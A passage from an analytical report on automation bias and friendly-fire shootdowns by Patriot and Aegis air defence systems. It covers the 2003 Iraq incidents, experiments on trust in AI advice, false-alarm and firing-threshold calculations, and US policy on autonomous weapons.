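The students in Skitka's study always had an accurate gauge to check, but air defence crews often do not. When Patriot displayed a missile symbol heading for Echo Battery in April 2003, the predicted launch and impact points seemed to support the identification. The computer had calculated those points from the same track, so they added little evidence. Comparing them with the symbol would have made even an alert operator more confident in the mistake.

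The object's speed would have been a better check, unless radar interference had created the track and made the speed false too. More careful checking would have helped on Vincennes, where Aegis had the correct altitude, but it helps little when every available reading is wrong because of the same error.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane's e-mail led the Army Research Laboratory to examine the 2003 shootdowns in what became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the engagements, but Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the boards, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

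The team's causal model begins years before the war with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. Nobody had worked out which tasks would remain for Patriot's operators, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they would affect the whole system's reliability. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but the Army assumed, without testing it, that operators would compensate. The model also includes as causes what one of the inquiries called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and the Army's failure to tell crews about the known faults.

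Units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to pack up and move the equipment, by repeating set routines. Evaluators tested them on the same routines. A crew could pass every evaluation without ever meeting an ambiguous track, and both the crew and its commander would conclude that it was ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery and battalion control stations, where they had to judge whether the computer was right. In the team's model, these practices led to automation bias in combat.

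Hawley also asked why the Army's specialists in human performance had not raised the alarm in 20 years. They had concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires, and kept assessing Patriot as if people operated it by hand. When tests revealed mistakes by operators, officials tended to dismiss them as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them.

The model is plausible as history but weaker as proof of cause. Vane had already complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the work, and Hawley had been warning of it since 1992, so both expected the project's conclusion. The team studied two shootdowns and did not compare those crews with others that held their fire, such as Alpha Battery's. Alpha's officers presumably had much the same training as Echo's, so training cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions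 about training and automation, and the model explains why two different crews made much the same mistake within two weeks, which the incidents alone do not.

Hawley later wrote more broadly that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew becomes a "de facto fully automated system", even with someone at the controls. In semi-automatic mode, this is true when the operator watches closely but approves whatever the computer recommends, because the only difference from automatic fire is a short delay. If the operator fails to respond, however, the system does not fire.

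### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. Usually, a human analyst or an AI system then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

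Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

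However, the study measured how often participants changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% among those who got none right and then received AI advice. For training missile crews, skill at the task may therefore be more relevant than knowledge of AI.

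Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

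Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot show this. The cadets took the test three years later, had more experience with AI, and had done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%). Adjusting statistically for these differences did not remove the gap, but a selective academy may also attract more careful people. The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The paper's text and tables give different overall rates for such changes, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

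Most earlier research on American soldiers and AI had asked about their attitudes, which may predict their behaviour poorly. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine, for example, had expressed the right attitude on the questionnaire.

### When crews trust the system too little

Supervisors can also trust the automation too little, which Hawley fears would keep it from coping with a saturation attack. Kahn and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to reject a computer's good advice. They report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than misplaced trust.

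Those figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly kept that answer would then count as rejecting the AI's advice. The experiment shows that people often keep their first answer, but not that they distrust computers nearly half the time.

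Their historical example is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected this, but Aegis had recorded accurate data without identifying the aircraft. The crew overlooked good data rather than rejecting a correct recommendation.

Training that only makes operators more suspicious could save a few friendly aircraft but lose the base, so operators need to learn which recommendations to distrust. Suppose Patriot recommends 100 engagements, 95 against real missiles and 5 against friendly aircraft, and every interceptor hits. A crew that approves everything destroys all five aircraft, just as automatic mode would. A crew that rejects wrong recommendations as often as Skitka's students did (35%) destroys about three, and one that does as well as the cadets (about 92%) usually destroys none. But if a crew also rejects one valid recommendation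 in ten, it lets nine or ten missiles through.

### From students to missile crews

The students and survey participants had never operated a missile battery, and their mistakes killed no one. The results with airline-type pilots suggest that professional experience does not remove automation bias. Some groups may be much less prone to it, as the results with cadets suggest. We cannot estimate from either result how often a trained Patriot crew would approve a mistaken engagement. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew sees a symbol that the computer has already chosen.

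In some ways, Skitka's students had an easier task than a real crew. Their aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, so they were often reminded that it could be wrong. A crew may serve for months without seeing its system make a serious mistake. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

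Greater reliability can still make the system safer, even if operators become less likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose an aid gives a wrong instruction 6% of the time and people follow 65% of those instructions, so that 3.9% of all cases end in error. If engineers cut the wrong instructions to 1% and people, now more trusting, follow 90% of them, only 0.9% of cases end in error. The danger is greatest when a system that was reliable in tests meets unfamiliar conditions, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft, because it then makes many more mistakes while crews still trust it as much as before.

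Crews can change those habits quickly. The day after shooting down the F/A-18, Echo Battery's crew ignored 15 missile symbols. If any of the 15 had been a real missile, people might have died because of the crew's new distrust.

### Training and displays that helped

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). This is discouraging for Patriot, whose control station already seats an officer and an assistant in front of the same computer's tracks. Training about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission. If this holds for missile crews, such training would help operators who must approve each shot more than supervisors who must notice an automatic one and stop it.

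In *Accountability and automation bias*, an experiment on the same two errors, holding people responsible for the result had a broader effect. Participants who had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so a commander's order to feel accountable might achieve little. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs they would have expected but that had never appeared, much as the operators on Vincennes remembered altitudes that the ship's tapes contradicted.

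After the loss of Iran Air 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In one of its experiments, published in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained naval teams to recognise rising stress and to pass information to their leader before being asked. The trained teams did better in simulated engagements than before the training, and better than a control group.

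Others in the programme built an experimental display that showed how a track's altitude and range had changed over time, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as hostile. Experienced officers who used it in simulations asked fewer questions about basic track data and kept a better grasp of the most important contacts. On Vincennes, such a display would have shown the captain that the airliner was climbing. It would have helped the Patriot crews less if their tracks were false, though a plot of speed might have revealed that an aircraft had been misclassified.

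Hawley recommended replacing Patriot crews' rote drills with repeated practice on difficult and ambiguous cases, so that the crews would learn when to doubt the system. By 2007 the Army had tried a simulator-based version of this training in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit whose Echo Battery had shot down the F/A-18. Hawley called it a tentative first step and gave no figures comparing the battalion's crews with others.

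## How often the wrong target is hit

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The best-known figure for Patriot's mistakes that year, 18%, is the share of these engagements in which the target was friendly. An aircrew's risk of being shot down by Patriot on any one flight was much lower. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,500.

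Both rates rest on only two events, so a wide range of underlying rates is reasonably consistent with each. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52% for two mistakes in 11 engagements, and about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700 for two losses in 41,000 sorties. These intervals treat each engagement or flight as independent, but the batteries shared software and training, so the real uncertainty is wider.

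The 18% rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, even though friendly aircrews would have been no safer.

Even the number of engagements is uncertain. The Board received a briefing titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 separate firings. Some may have been second shots at the same missile, or shots by the four allied countries that also had Patriots in the war. If the two shootdowns accounted for two of 15 volleys, the rate would be 13%.

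The rate of one loss per 20,500 sorties understates the risk to aircraft that flew near a Patriot battery, because many flights never did. Other flights passed several batteries, and the Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, Patriot made one fatal mistake per million sightings. The coalition had up to 62 batteries, which could have operated for 1,860 battery-days in 30 days, or 930 for each aircraft lost. At that rate, a single battery would make one such mistake about every two and a half years, and 62 batteries together would make one every 15 days.

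*Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares American friendly-fire deaths in the 1991 Gulf War with two totals. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%, but those 35 deaths equal well under 1% of the enemy dead, who numbered at least 20,000. The office preferred the comparison with American deaths for wars that the United States was almost certain to win, because the open question in such wars is how many Americans will die. It thought the comparison with enemy losses made more sense in a war between equals, where relative losses help decide the winner.

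### Two incidents or three

The Army counts two fratricides involving Patriot in 2003, and the Defense Science Board counts three. The Board included an incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, because it was examining every case of friendly fire in which Patriot was "involved". Hawley was examining the decisions of Patriot crews, and the Patriot crew in the F-16 incident did not fire. SpaceNews also counted three, but it described the F-16 incident as a "close call" in which a battery locked on to the aircraft, and did not mention that the pilot fired a missile in response.

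Either total is reasonable, but only the Army's can be divided by the 11 engagements to give an error rate. The total of three includes the F-16's attack, which was not a Patriot engagement, so the resulting 27% would be meaningless.

### When most alarms are false

Friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles in 2003 that even a very accurate system would have produced many false alarms. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, rounding down from about 4,600. If *d* is the share of missiles that the system detects, *r* the number of friendly flights per missile, and *f* the chance that it misclassifies a friendly flight as a missile, then

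share of alarms that are real = *d* / (*d* + *r* × *f*).

Suppose that there are 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, and that the system detects every missile but misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000. It then raises 0.4 false alarms per missile on average, so about 71% of its alarms (1 / 1.4) are real. If it misclassifies one flight in 1,000, it raises four false alarms per missile, and only 20% of its alarms are real. For 99% of alarms to be real, it could misclassify no more than about one flight in 400,000.

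In this example, a missile symbol is wrong four times out of five, even though the system classifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. An operator who hears only the second figure might expect missile symbols to be right 99.9% of the time. In a heavy attack, with ten friendly flights to each missile and the same error rate, 99% of missile symbols would be correct. A crew that learned to trust Patriot in an exercise with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would therefore have trusted it too much in Iraq.

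Of the 11 alarms on which crews fired, nine (82%) were real and two led to the mistaken shootdowns. The television reporter Riggs reported that Alpha Battery also saw a false missile symbol on 2 April and that Echo Battery saw 15 the next day. Those 16 would bring the total to 18 false alarms and nine real ones, so only a third would be real. Riggs relied on unnamed sources, and one fault may have produced several symbols. Still, the system's error rate was probably well above the one in 20,500 implied by the losses alone.

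The calculation is greatly simplified. It assumes that every flight was equally likely to be misclassified, although a jet without a working transponder diving towards a battery was at far greater risk than a tanker circling over Saudi Arabia. It ignores false tracks where there is no aircraft, and missiles that the radar misses. It also assumes that the missiles were spread evenly over the month. In practice, a satellite or another radar may report a launch, and for the next few minutes there might be only 100 friendly flights in view for each missile. At one error in 1,000, about 91% of alarms would then be real. An alarm is therefore more trustworthy when it is accompanied by an independent launch warning.

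### When firing is worth the risk

A crew may be right to fire even when an alarm is probably false, if a real missile would do enough harm. The threshold applied earlier to Patriot and to USS Vincennes comes from comparing two expected losses. If *p* is the probability that the target is hostile, firing costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, where *F* is the loss from hitting a friend, and holding fire costs *pM*, where *M* is the loss from letting a missile through. Firing is better when

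(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the friendly aircraft is a jet with a crew of two, and a missile with a conventional warhead would kill five people on average, since many land where there are few people. Firing then saves more lives than it takes, on average, if more than 2/7 of alarms (about 29%) are real. A battery crew should fire if 71% of alarms are real and hold fire if 20% are.

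A chemical warhead that would kill 200 people lowers the threshold to 1%, and a nuclear warhead that would kill 100,000 lowers it to 0.002%. In both cases, the crew should fire even if four alarms in five are false. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold is 98% for the conventional warhead, 59% for the chemical one and 0.3% for the nuclear one. These death tolls are illustrative.

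Crews seldom know what a missile is carrying. A 2% chance that the warhead is chemical raises the average loss from 5 deaths to 8.9. The share of alarms that must be real to justify the risk of shooting down a two-seat jet then falls from 29% to 18%. If 20% of alarms are real, the right decision changes from holding fire to firing.

The threat of chemical warheads justified firing on weaker evidence, and it also left Patriot crews less time to gather evidence. According to the Defense Science Board, fear of these warheads led the coalition to want interceptions at high altitude, which made the Iraqi missiles harder targets. A missile falling at 1,500 metres a second covers 10 km in about 7 seconds, so a crew that must hit it 10 km higher has about 7 seconds less to decide.

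The formula assumes that the crew must fire now or never. If they can wait ten seconds and look again, waiting may be better even when *p* is above the threshold. The formula also assumes that someone can put a number on each loss. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war. If it saved 200 by stopping nine missiles, that is about 22 lives per missile, which gives a threshold of 8% for a two-seat jet. That supports engaging missiles on modest evidence, but the nine successful engagements could have happened without shooting down the Tornado or the F/A-18. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons inspector at the Pentagon, told the same publication that operators could probably have had more say without adding too much time.

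*F* may be larger than the number of people aboard. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that friendly fire damages morale more than equal losses caused by the enemy, makes troops too cautious and causes friction between allies. Echo Battery's distrust of its display after the loss of the F/A-18 may be an example.

According to the office, stricter safeguards against mistaken shootdowns reduce losses to friendly fire but eventually increase losses to the enemy, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of strictness. Its example is weak because the facts are disputed. Critics alleged that strict identification rules in 1991 had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, but the Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet. The principle does not depend on that case, since a crew that never fires avoids hitting friendly aircraft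 but also cannot stop enemy ones.

### The disputed loss of a Ukrainian F-16

On 26 August 2024 a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. The jet had been in Ukraine only a few weeks and was hunting cruise missiles alongside Patriot and other ground batteries. Ukraine's General Staff said it lost contact with the jet as the aircraft approached its next target.

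Mariana Bezuhla, deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, claimed that a Patriot had shot down the Ukrainian F-16 because of poor coordination between units. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot* noted that nobody had presented evidence for this. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, attacked her claims on the day President Zelenskyy dismissed him. Zelenskyy spoke only of protecting personnel and strengthening command, so the dismissal is not evidence of what happened to the jet.

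Press reports based on unnamed sources contradict one another about whether a Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16. Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire from Patriot* (2024) describes two reports from the same day. The New York Times cited two senior American military officials who thought a Patriot was unlikely to be responsible, while The Telegraph reported that the early investigation pointed to a Patriot. American experts had by then joined the Ukrainian inquiry, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says US experts are helping figure out why a Ukrainian F-16*.

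Breaking Defense's *Ukraine's lost F-16* (2024) offers another explanation, that the jet flew through the debris of a Russian missile that the defenders had just destroyed. A defence industry executive said that Ukraine had already lost four fighters this way. If so, the F-16's loss does not belong in a count of mistaken engagements. The article also reports that neither Ukraine's fighters nor its ground batteries were using IFF on these missions.

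In February 2025 a Wall Street Journal opinion column revived the Patriot theory. According to Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, the column's sources thought the cause might have been that Link 16 was disabled on the Patriots given to Ukraine. Link 16 is a data link through which units share the positions of aircraft, not a friend-or-foe system as Oliynyk calls it. Without Link 16 or IFF, a Patriot crew would have lacked two of the usual ways to recognise the jet. That makes a mistaken shot more plausible, but it is equally consistent with the debris theory. Ukraine has not confirmed that a Patriot fired at the F-16, and no public account gives the engagement mode of any battery nearby.

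### The incidents side by side

The table lists the mistaken attacks from this and earlier sections. It leaves out accidents with a mechanical cause. It also leaves out the drone wreckage that hit USS Antrim, because the gun had fired at the right target. "Unknown" means that public accounts do not settle the point.

| Incident | Mode | Who decided to fire | Faulty information |
|---|---|---|---|
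| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | Setting censored; the launch needed human approval | The captain | Airliner labelled an F-14; false reports of a descent |
| USS Iwo Jima, 1989 (Phalanx) | Unknown | Unknown for the second burst | Falling drone treated as a live threat |
| USS Missouri, 1991 (Phalanx) | Automatic | Nobody at the time; the crew had selected automatic | Chaff treated as a missile |
| US Navy A-6, 1996 (Phalanx) | Unknown | The gunnery officer | Unknown; he gave the order before the jet was clear |
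| RAF Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | Unknown; probably needed approval | The crew, according to both inquiries | Aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply |
| Patriot radar, 2003 (US F-16) | Battery's mode unknown; it did not fire | The F-16 pilot | American radar taken for an enemy one |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 (Patriot) | Automatic for ballistic missiles, with launchers on standby | Disputed; battalion staff ordered the launchers to ready | Aircraft or interference classified as a ballistic missile |
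| Ukraine International 752, 2020 (Iranian launcher) | Needed human approval | The operator, without permission | Bearings wrong by over 100 degrees |
| Ukrainian F-16, 2024 (Patriot alleged) | Unknown | Unknown; possibly nobody | Unknown |
| US Navy F/A-18F, 2024 (Aegis) | Needed human approval | The captain | Jet taken for an anti-ship missile; faulty IFF and data link |
| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Probably a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Unknown |

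The recorded cause of some shootdowns depends on the source. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions no equipment fault in USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an F/A-18F. The War Zone, drawing on the full investigation, reports that the cruiser's Link 16 had been failing for weeks and that the sailors on watch did not know its IFF was not working. The investigators still held the captain responsible and called his decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent".

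The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists three F-15Es lost to friendly fire over Kuwait but does not name the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats a Kuwaiti Patriot as the likely cause, but this is the less well supported of the two explanations. Attributing the three losses to Patriot would more than double the number of aircraft it is known to have shot down by mistake.

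The last column cannot show what share of mistakes each fault caused, because several remedies might each have prevented the same mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a simulation of ground combat in which either perfect identification equipment or perfect knowledge of everyone's position alone eliminated friendly fire, so advocates of each could claim 100% of the benefit.

The column on who decided to fire lists only the people present. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases, argues that the causes of such accidents can go back decades, to the way the military buys software and how little say users have in its design. The table omits the engineers who set Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, though their choices helped put the wrong symbol on the crew's display.

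### Why the table cannot rank the modes

In five rows, a person apparently decided to fire an air defence weapon at what proved to be the wrong target: Iran Air 655, the A-6, the Tornado, Flight 752 and the F/A-18F. USS Missouri is the only case where it is clear that nobody made that decision. This count does not show that human approval is five times as dangerous as automatic mode.

That comparison would be valid only if crews had spent equal time in each mode. If they spent 99 hours in the mode that requires approval for each hour in automatic mode, the same incidents would mean that automatic mode was about 20 times as dangerous per hour. The services have not published how many hours crews spent in each mode, and they have disclosed few of the successful engagements in either.

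Captains and battery commanders tend to choose automatic firing when they expect missiles, and to require human approval when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. A higher rate of mistakes per hour under human approval might therefore reflect only the heavier friendly traffic. A fair comparison would match periods in each mode with similar numbers of friendly flights and incoming missiles, and would also count the missiles that got through because an operator was too slow.

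The record also leaves out most near misses, which probably makes human approval look worse than it is. When an operator refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft, there is usually no inquiry. The public knows that Alpha Battery held its fire in 2003 only because soldiers spoke to a reporter. The Navy did publish a near miss by the Gettysburg, whose second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, but it was already investigating the loss of the first F/A-18.

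CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues that governments should compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, instead of assuming that a weapon is safe because a person fires it. It found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. This is good evidence that people make many such mistakes, but most of these cases involved soldiers and aircrews making decisions about people on the ground, so they do not show how often missile crews err when approving a computer's recommendation.

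Mistaken shootdowns are so rare that a comparison would need a great deal of data. If an army changed how its crews use automatic mode, it would need about 61,000 sorties without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk to friendly aircraft had fallen below the old rate of one in 20,500 sorties. This uses the same calculation as the test of an Aegis doctrine statement, and it assumes that the old rate is known exactly. The coalition flew only about two-thirds as many sorties in the 30 days of 2003, and conditions would have to be similar throughout.

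## Who may authorise automatic firing and what changed after 2003

American policy treats a Patriot battery or an Aegis ship in automatic mode as an autonomous weapon, but usually exempts such weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update.

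### What the directive requires

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

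A weapon is exempt from the senior review if operators supervise it, it engages equipment rather than people, and it protects a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship from time-critical or saturation attacks. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx meet these conditions when they defend against missiles. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, whether or not the attack is time-critical.

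The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and regional commanders may not use it in other ways without approval. A crew that left automatic mode on to deal with one slow aircraft, with minutes to spare, would arguably fall outside the exemption. But this limit would not have protected the Tornado, even if the Patriot battery had been in automatic mode, because its display showed an anti-radiation missile a minute away, which is a time-critical attack.

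Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. Before development and again before fielding, officials must record why the weapon is exempt. The controls must clearly show which actions the operators perform and which the system performs. In April 2003, readying a Patriot launcher also fired it, which would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement. The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. The move to Iraq's airspace, where there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, was such a change.

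The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the glossary does not define. Work points out that the directive does not require a person to approve each shot or even to supervise the weapon throughout an engagement. People can exercise their judgment earlier, as an Aegis captain does when approving a doctrine statement. This flexibility is sensible when a missile is 13 seconds away, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether an operator passed a course but has no standard for how much judgment is appropriate.

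The directive is more explicit about risk. It calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never firing. The threshold calculations in earlier sections involve the same trade-off, but the directive gives no acceptable rate of unintended engagements.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It also complained of secrecy, recounting that a 2019 congressional research report said no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and that in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any had. Most air defence weapons qualify for the exemption, so the lack of known reviews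 for them is unsurprising.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, to update the directive again within 90 days. That deadline fell in September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. The White House also wants annual reviews to keep up with changes in AI.

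### From policy to permission for one crew

The directive governs which weapons the department may build and field. A crew gets permission to fire from its commanders, through the rules of engagement and the authority each level delegates to the one below. The table shows the main steps, based on the arrangements described in earlier sections.

| Who decides | What they authorise | How they can withdraw it |
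|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, or the ordinary purchasing process for exempt weapons | Building and fielding the weapon | Refuse to approve a new version |
| Regional commander | The rules of engagement | Change the rules |
| Air Force controlling authority, for Patriot | Patriot shots | Reserve every decision to fire |
| Ship's captain, for Aegis | Activating weapons doctrine | Deactivate it, or have the firing key turned to red |
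| Patriot crew | Individual shots, within those limits | Stop the engagement or leave automatic mode |

Withdrawing permission to fire does not change the weapon's settings. If a commander orders a battery not to fire but the crew leaves it in automatic mode with its launchers ready, the computer can still launch at an eligible track. To prevent this, the crew must also put the launchers on standby, set weapons hold or switch to semi-automatic mode. The reverse happened on USS Stark, where the crew had permission to fire but had left the weapon switched off.

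A recent memorandum on counter-drone weapons similarly separates approval to field a weapon from the rules for firing it. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the official announcement. Under the memorandum, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and finish most legal reviews within 10 days. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rules for using the weapons have not changed. Much will depend on whether officials count busier airspace as a material change, because a weapon that was safe at a remote base could be dangerous beside an airport even if the weapon itself is the same.

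### The Air Force takes back the decision to fire

After the F/A-18 was lost in April 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews could no longer fire at an apparent anti-radiation missile on their own authority, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done. Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission.

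In the earlier example, a battery detected a missile at 100 km and the crew had about 32 seconds to judge the track. If it takes 25 seconds (an illustrative figure) to ask the Air Force controller and get an answer, the crew has 7 seconds to decide whether to ask. If four such missiles arrive together and each request occupies the controller for 10 seconds, the controller can give permission in time for only three.

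Whether the rule would have saved lives overall depends on how many missiles it would have let through. Suppose it had applied from the start of the war and had prevented both shootdowns, saving three airmen. Iraq fired nine missiles at defended areas. If each missile that got through would have killed five people on average, the rule would have caused more deaths than it prevented once it let through more than one missile in 15. At 22 deaths per missile, the threshold is one in 66. These calculations leave out other harm from fratricide, such as pilots attacking friendly radars.

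The rule did no harm during the invasion, because no more ballistic missiles came and Patriot units did not fire again. Hawley fairly calls this luck, but the Air Force also had reason to think the balance of risks had shifted, since Iraq's forces were collapsing while coalition aircraft were still flying in large numbers. The rule is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, and Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

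A commander can reduce the trade-off by giving permission in advance for a limited time and kind of target. After a satellite detects a launch, for example, the commander might allow batteries in the missile's path to engage ballistic missiles for the next ten minutes. That limit would have protected the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, but perhaps not the F/A-18, which appeared as a ballistic one. Advance permission matters because crews may have very little time to act. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said after Iran's attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 that the Patriot crews there had expected to have about two minutes to succeed or fail.

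### A fire coordination centre

The Army looked for a remedy that would leave the firing decision with Patriot units but have better-informed people make it. In October 2004 the Army Research Laboratory recommended rethinking how work was divided between the computer, the crew and headquarters, and training more capable crews. Hawley explains that the aim was for soldiers to make the firing decisions themselves rather than simply accept the computer's recommendations.

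The main change to the command arrangements was a fire coordination centre, a new team within the battalion's command post that Hawley compares to an Aegis ship's combat information centre. With this change, the Army implicitly accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. If the centre succeeded, it would take over the decision to fire from the existing battery and battalion shelters.

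The centre had to give its staff a more accurate picture in time to act, but consulting each extra person or source adds a few seconds. A larger team also helps only if it has information that the batteries lack. On 2 April 2003, the battalion staff had more people than Echo Battery and reached the same wrong conclusion from the same Patriot tracks.

### The 2006 test

The Army tested the centre in 2006, along with a software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6, which was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley's team helped evaluate the test and watched the unit prepare for it from autumn 2005.

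The unit completed its scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not perform at the required level. The trainers concentrated on getting through training events and spent too little time on air battles. They also used inadequate standards and gave crews poor feedback. The researchers had already told the Army about most of these faults.

Fratricides then recurred in the test, as did conditions that lead to them, with computers dropping tracks or matching them wrongly and units losing their network connections. Hawley calls such events "all-too-frequent" and says many of the human errors of 2003 reappeared with similar results. He gives no count, so nobody can compare the test with the war, in which two of 11 engagements were mistakes. Testers also tend to create confusing situations on purpose, which would raise the number of mistakes.

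The result is strong evidence that the upgrade did not solve the problem for crews trained in the usual way, but much weaker evidence about the fire coordination centre. Hawley warned that poor preparation would make it hard to judge the new software and command arrangements. A better-trained unit might have used the same equipment well, or might have exposed faults in it that training could not fix.

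The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgraded Patriot required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley infers that the system had become too complex for its crews to use effectively without better training. Yet the request to release the upgrade to units described the system as sound and mostly ignored these problems. The Army's test rules made that easier by treating soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than part of the system's performance. Testers relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators new to a function may not know what they are missing.

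### Training and later tests

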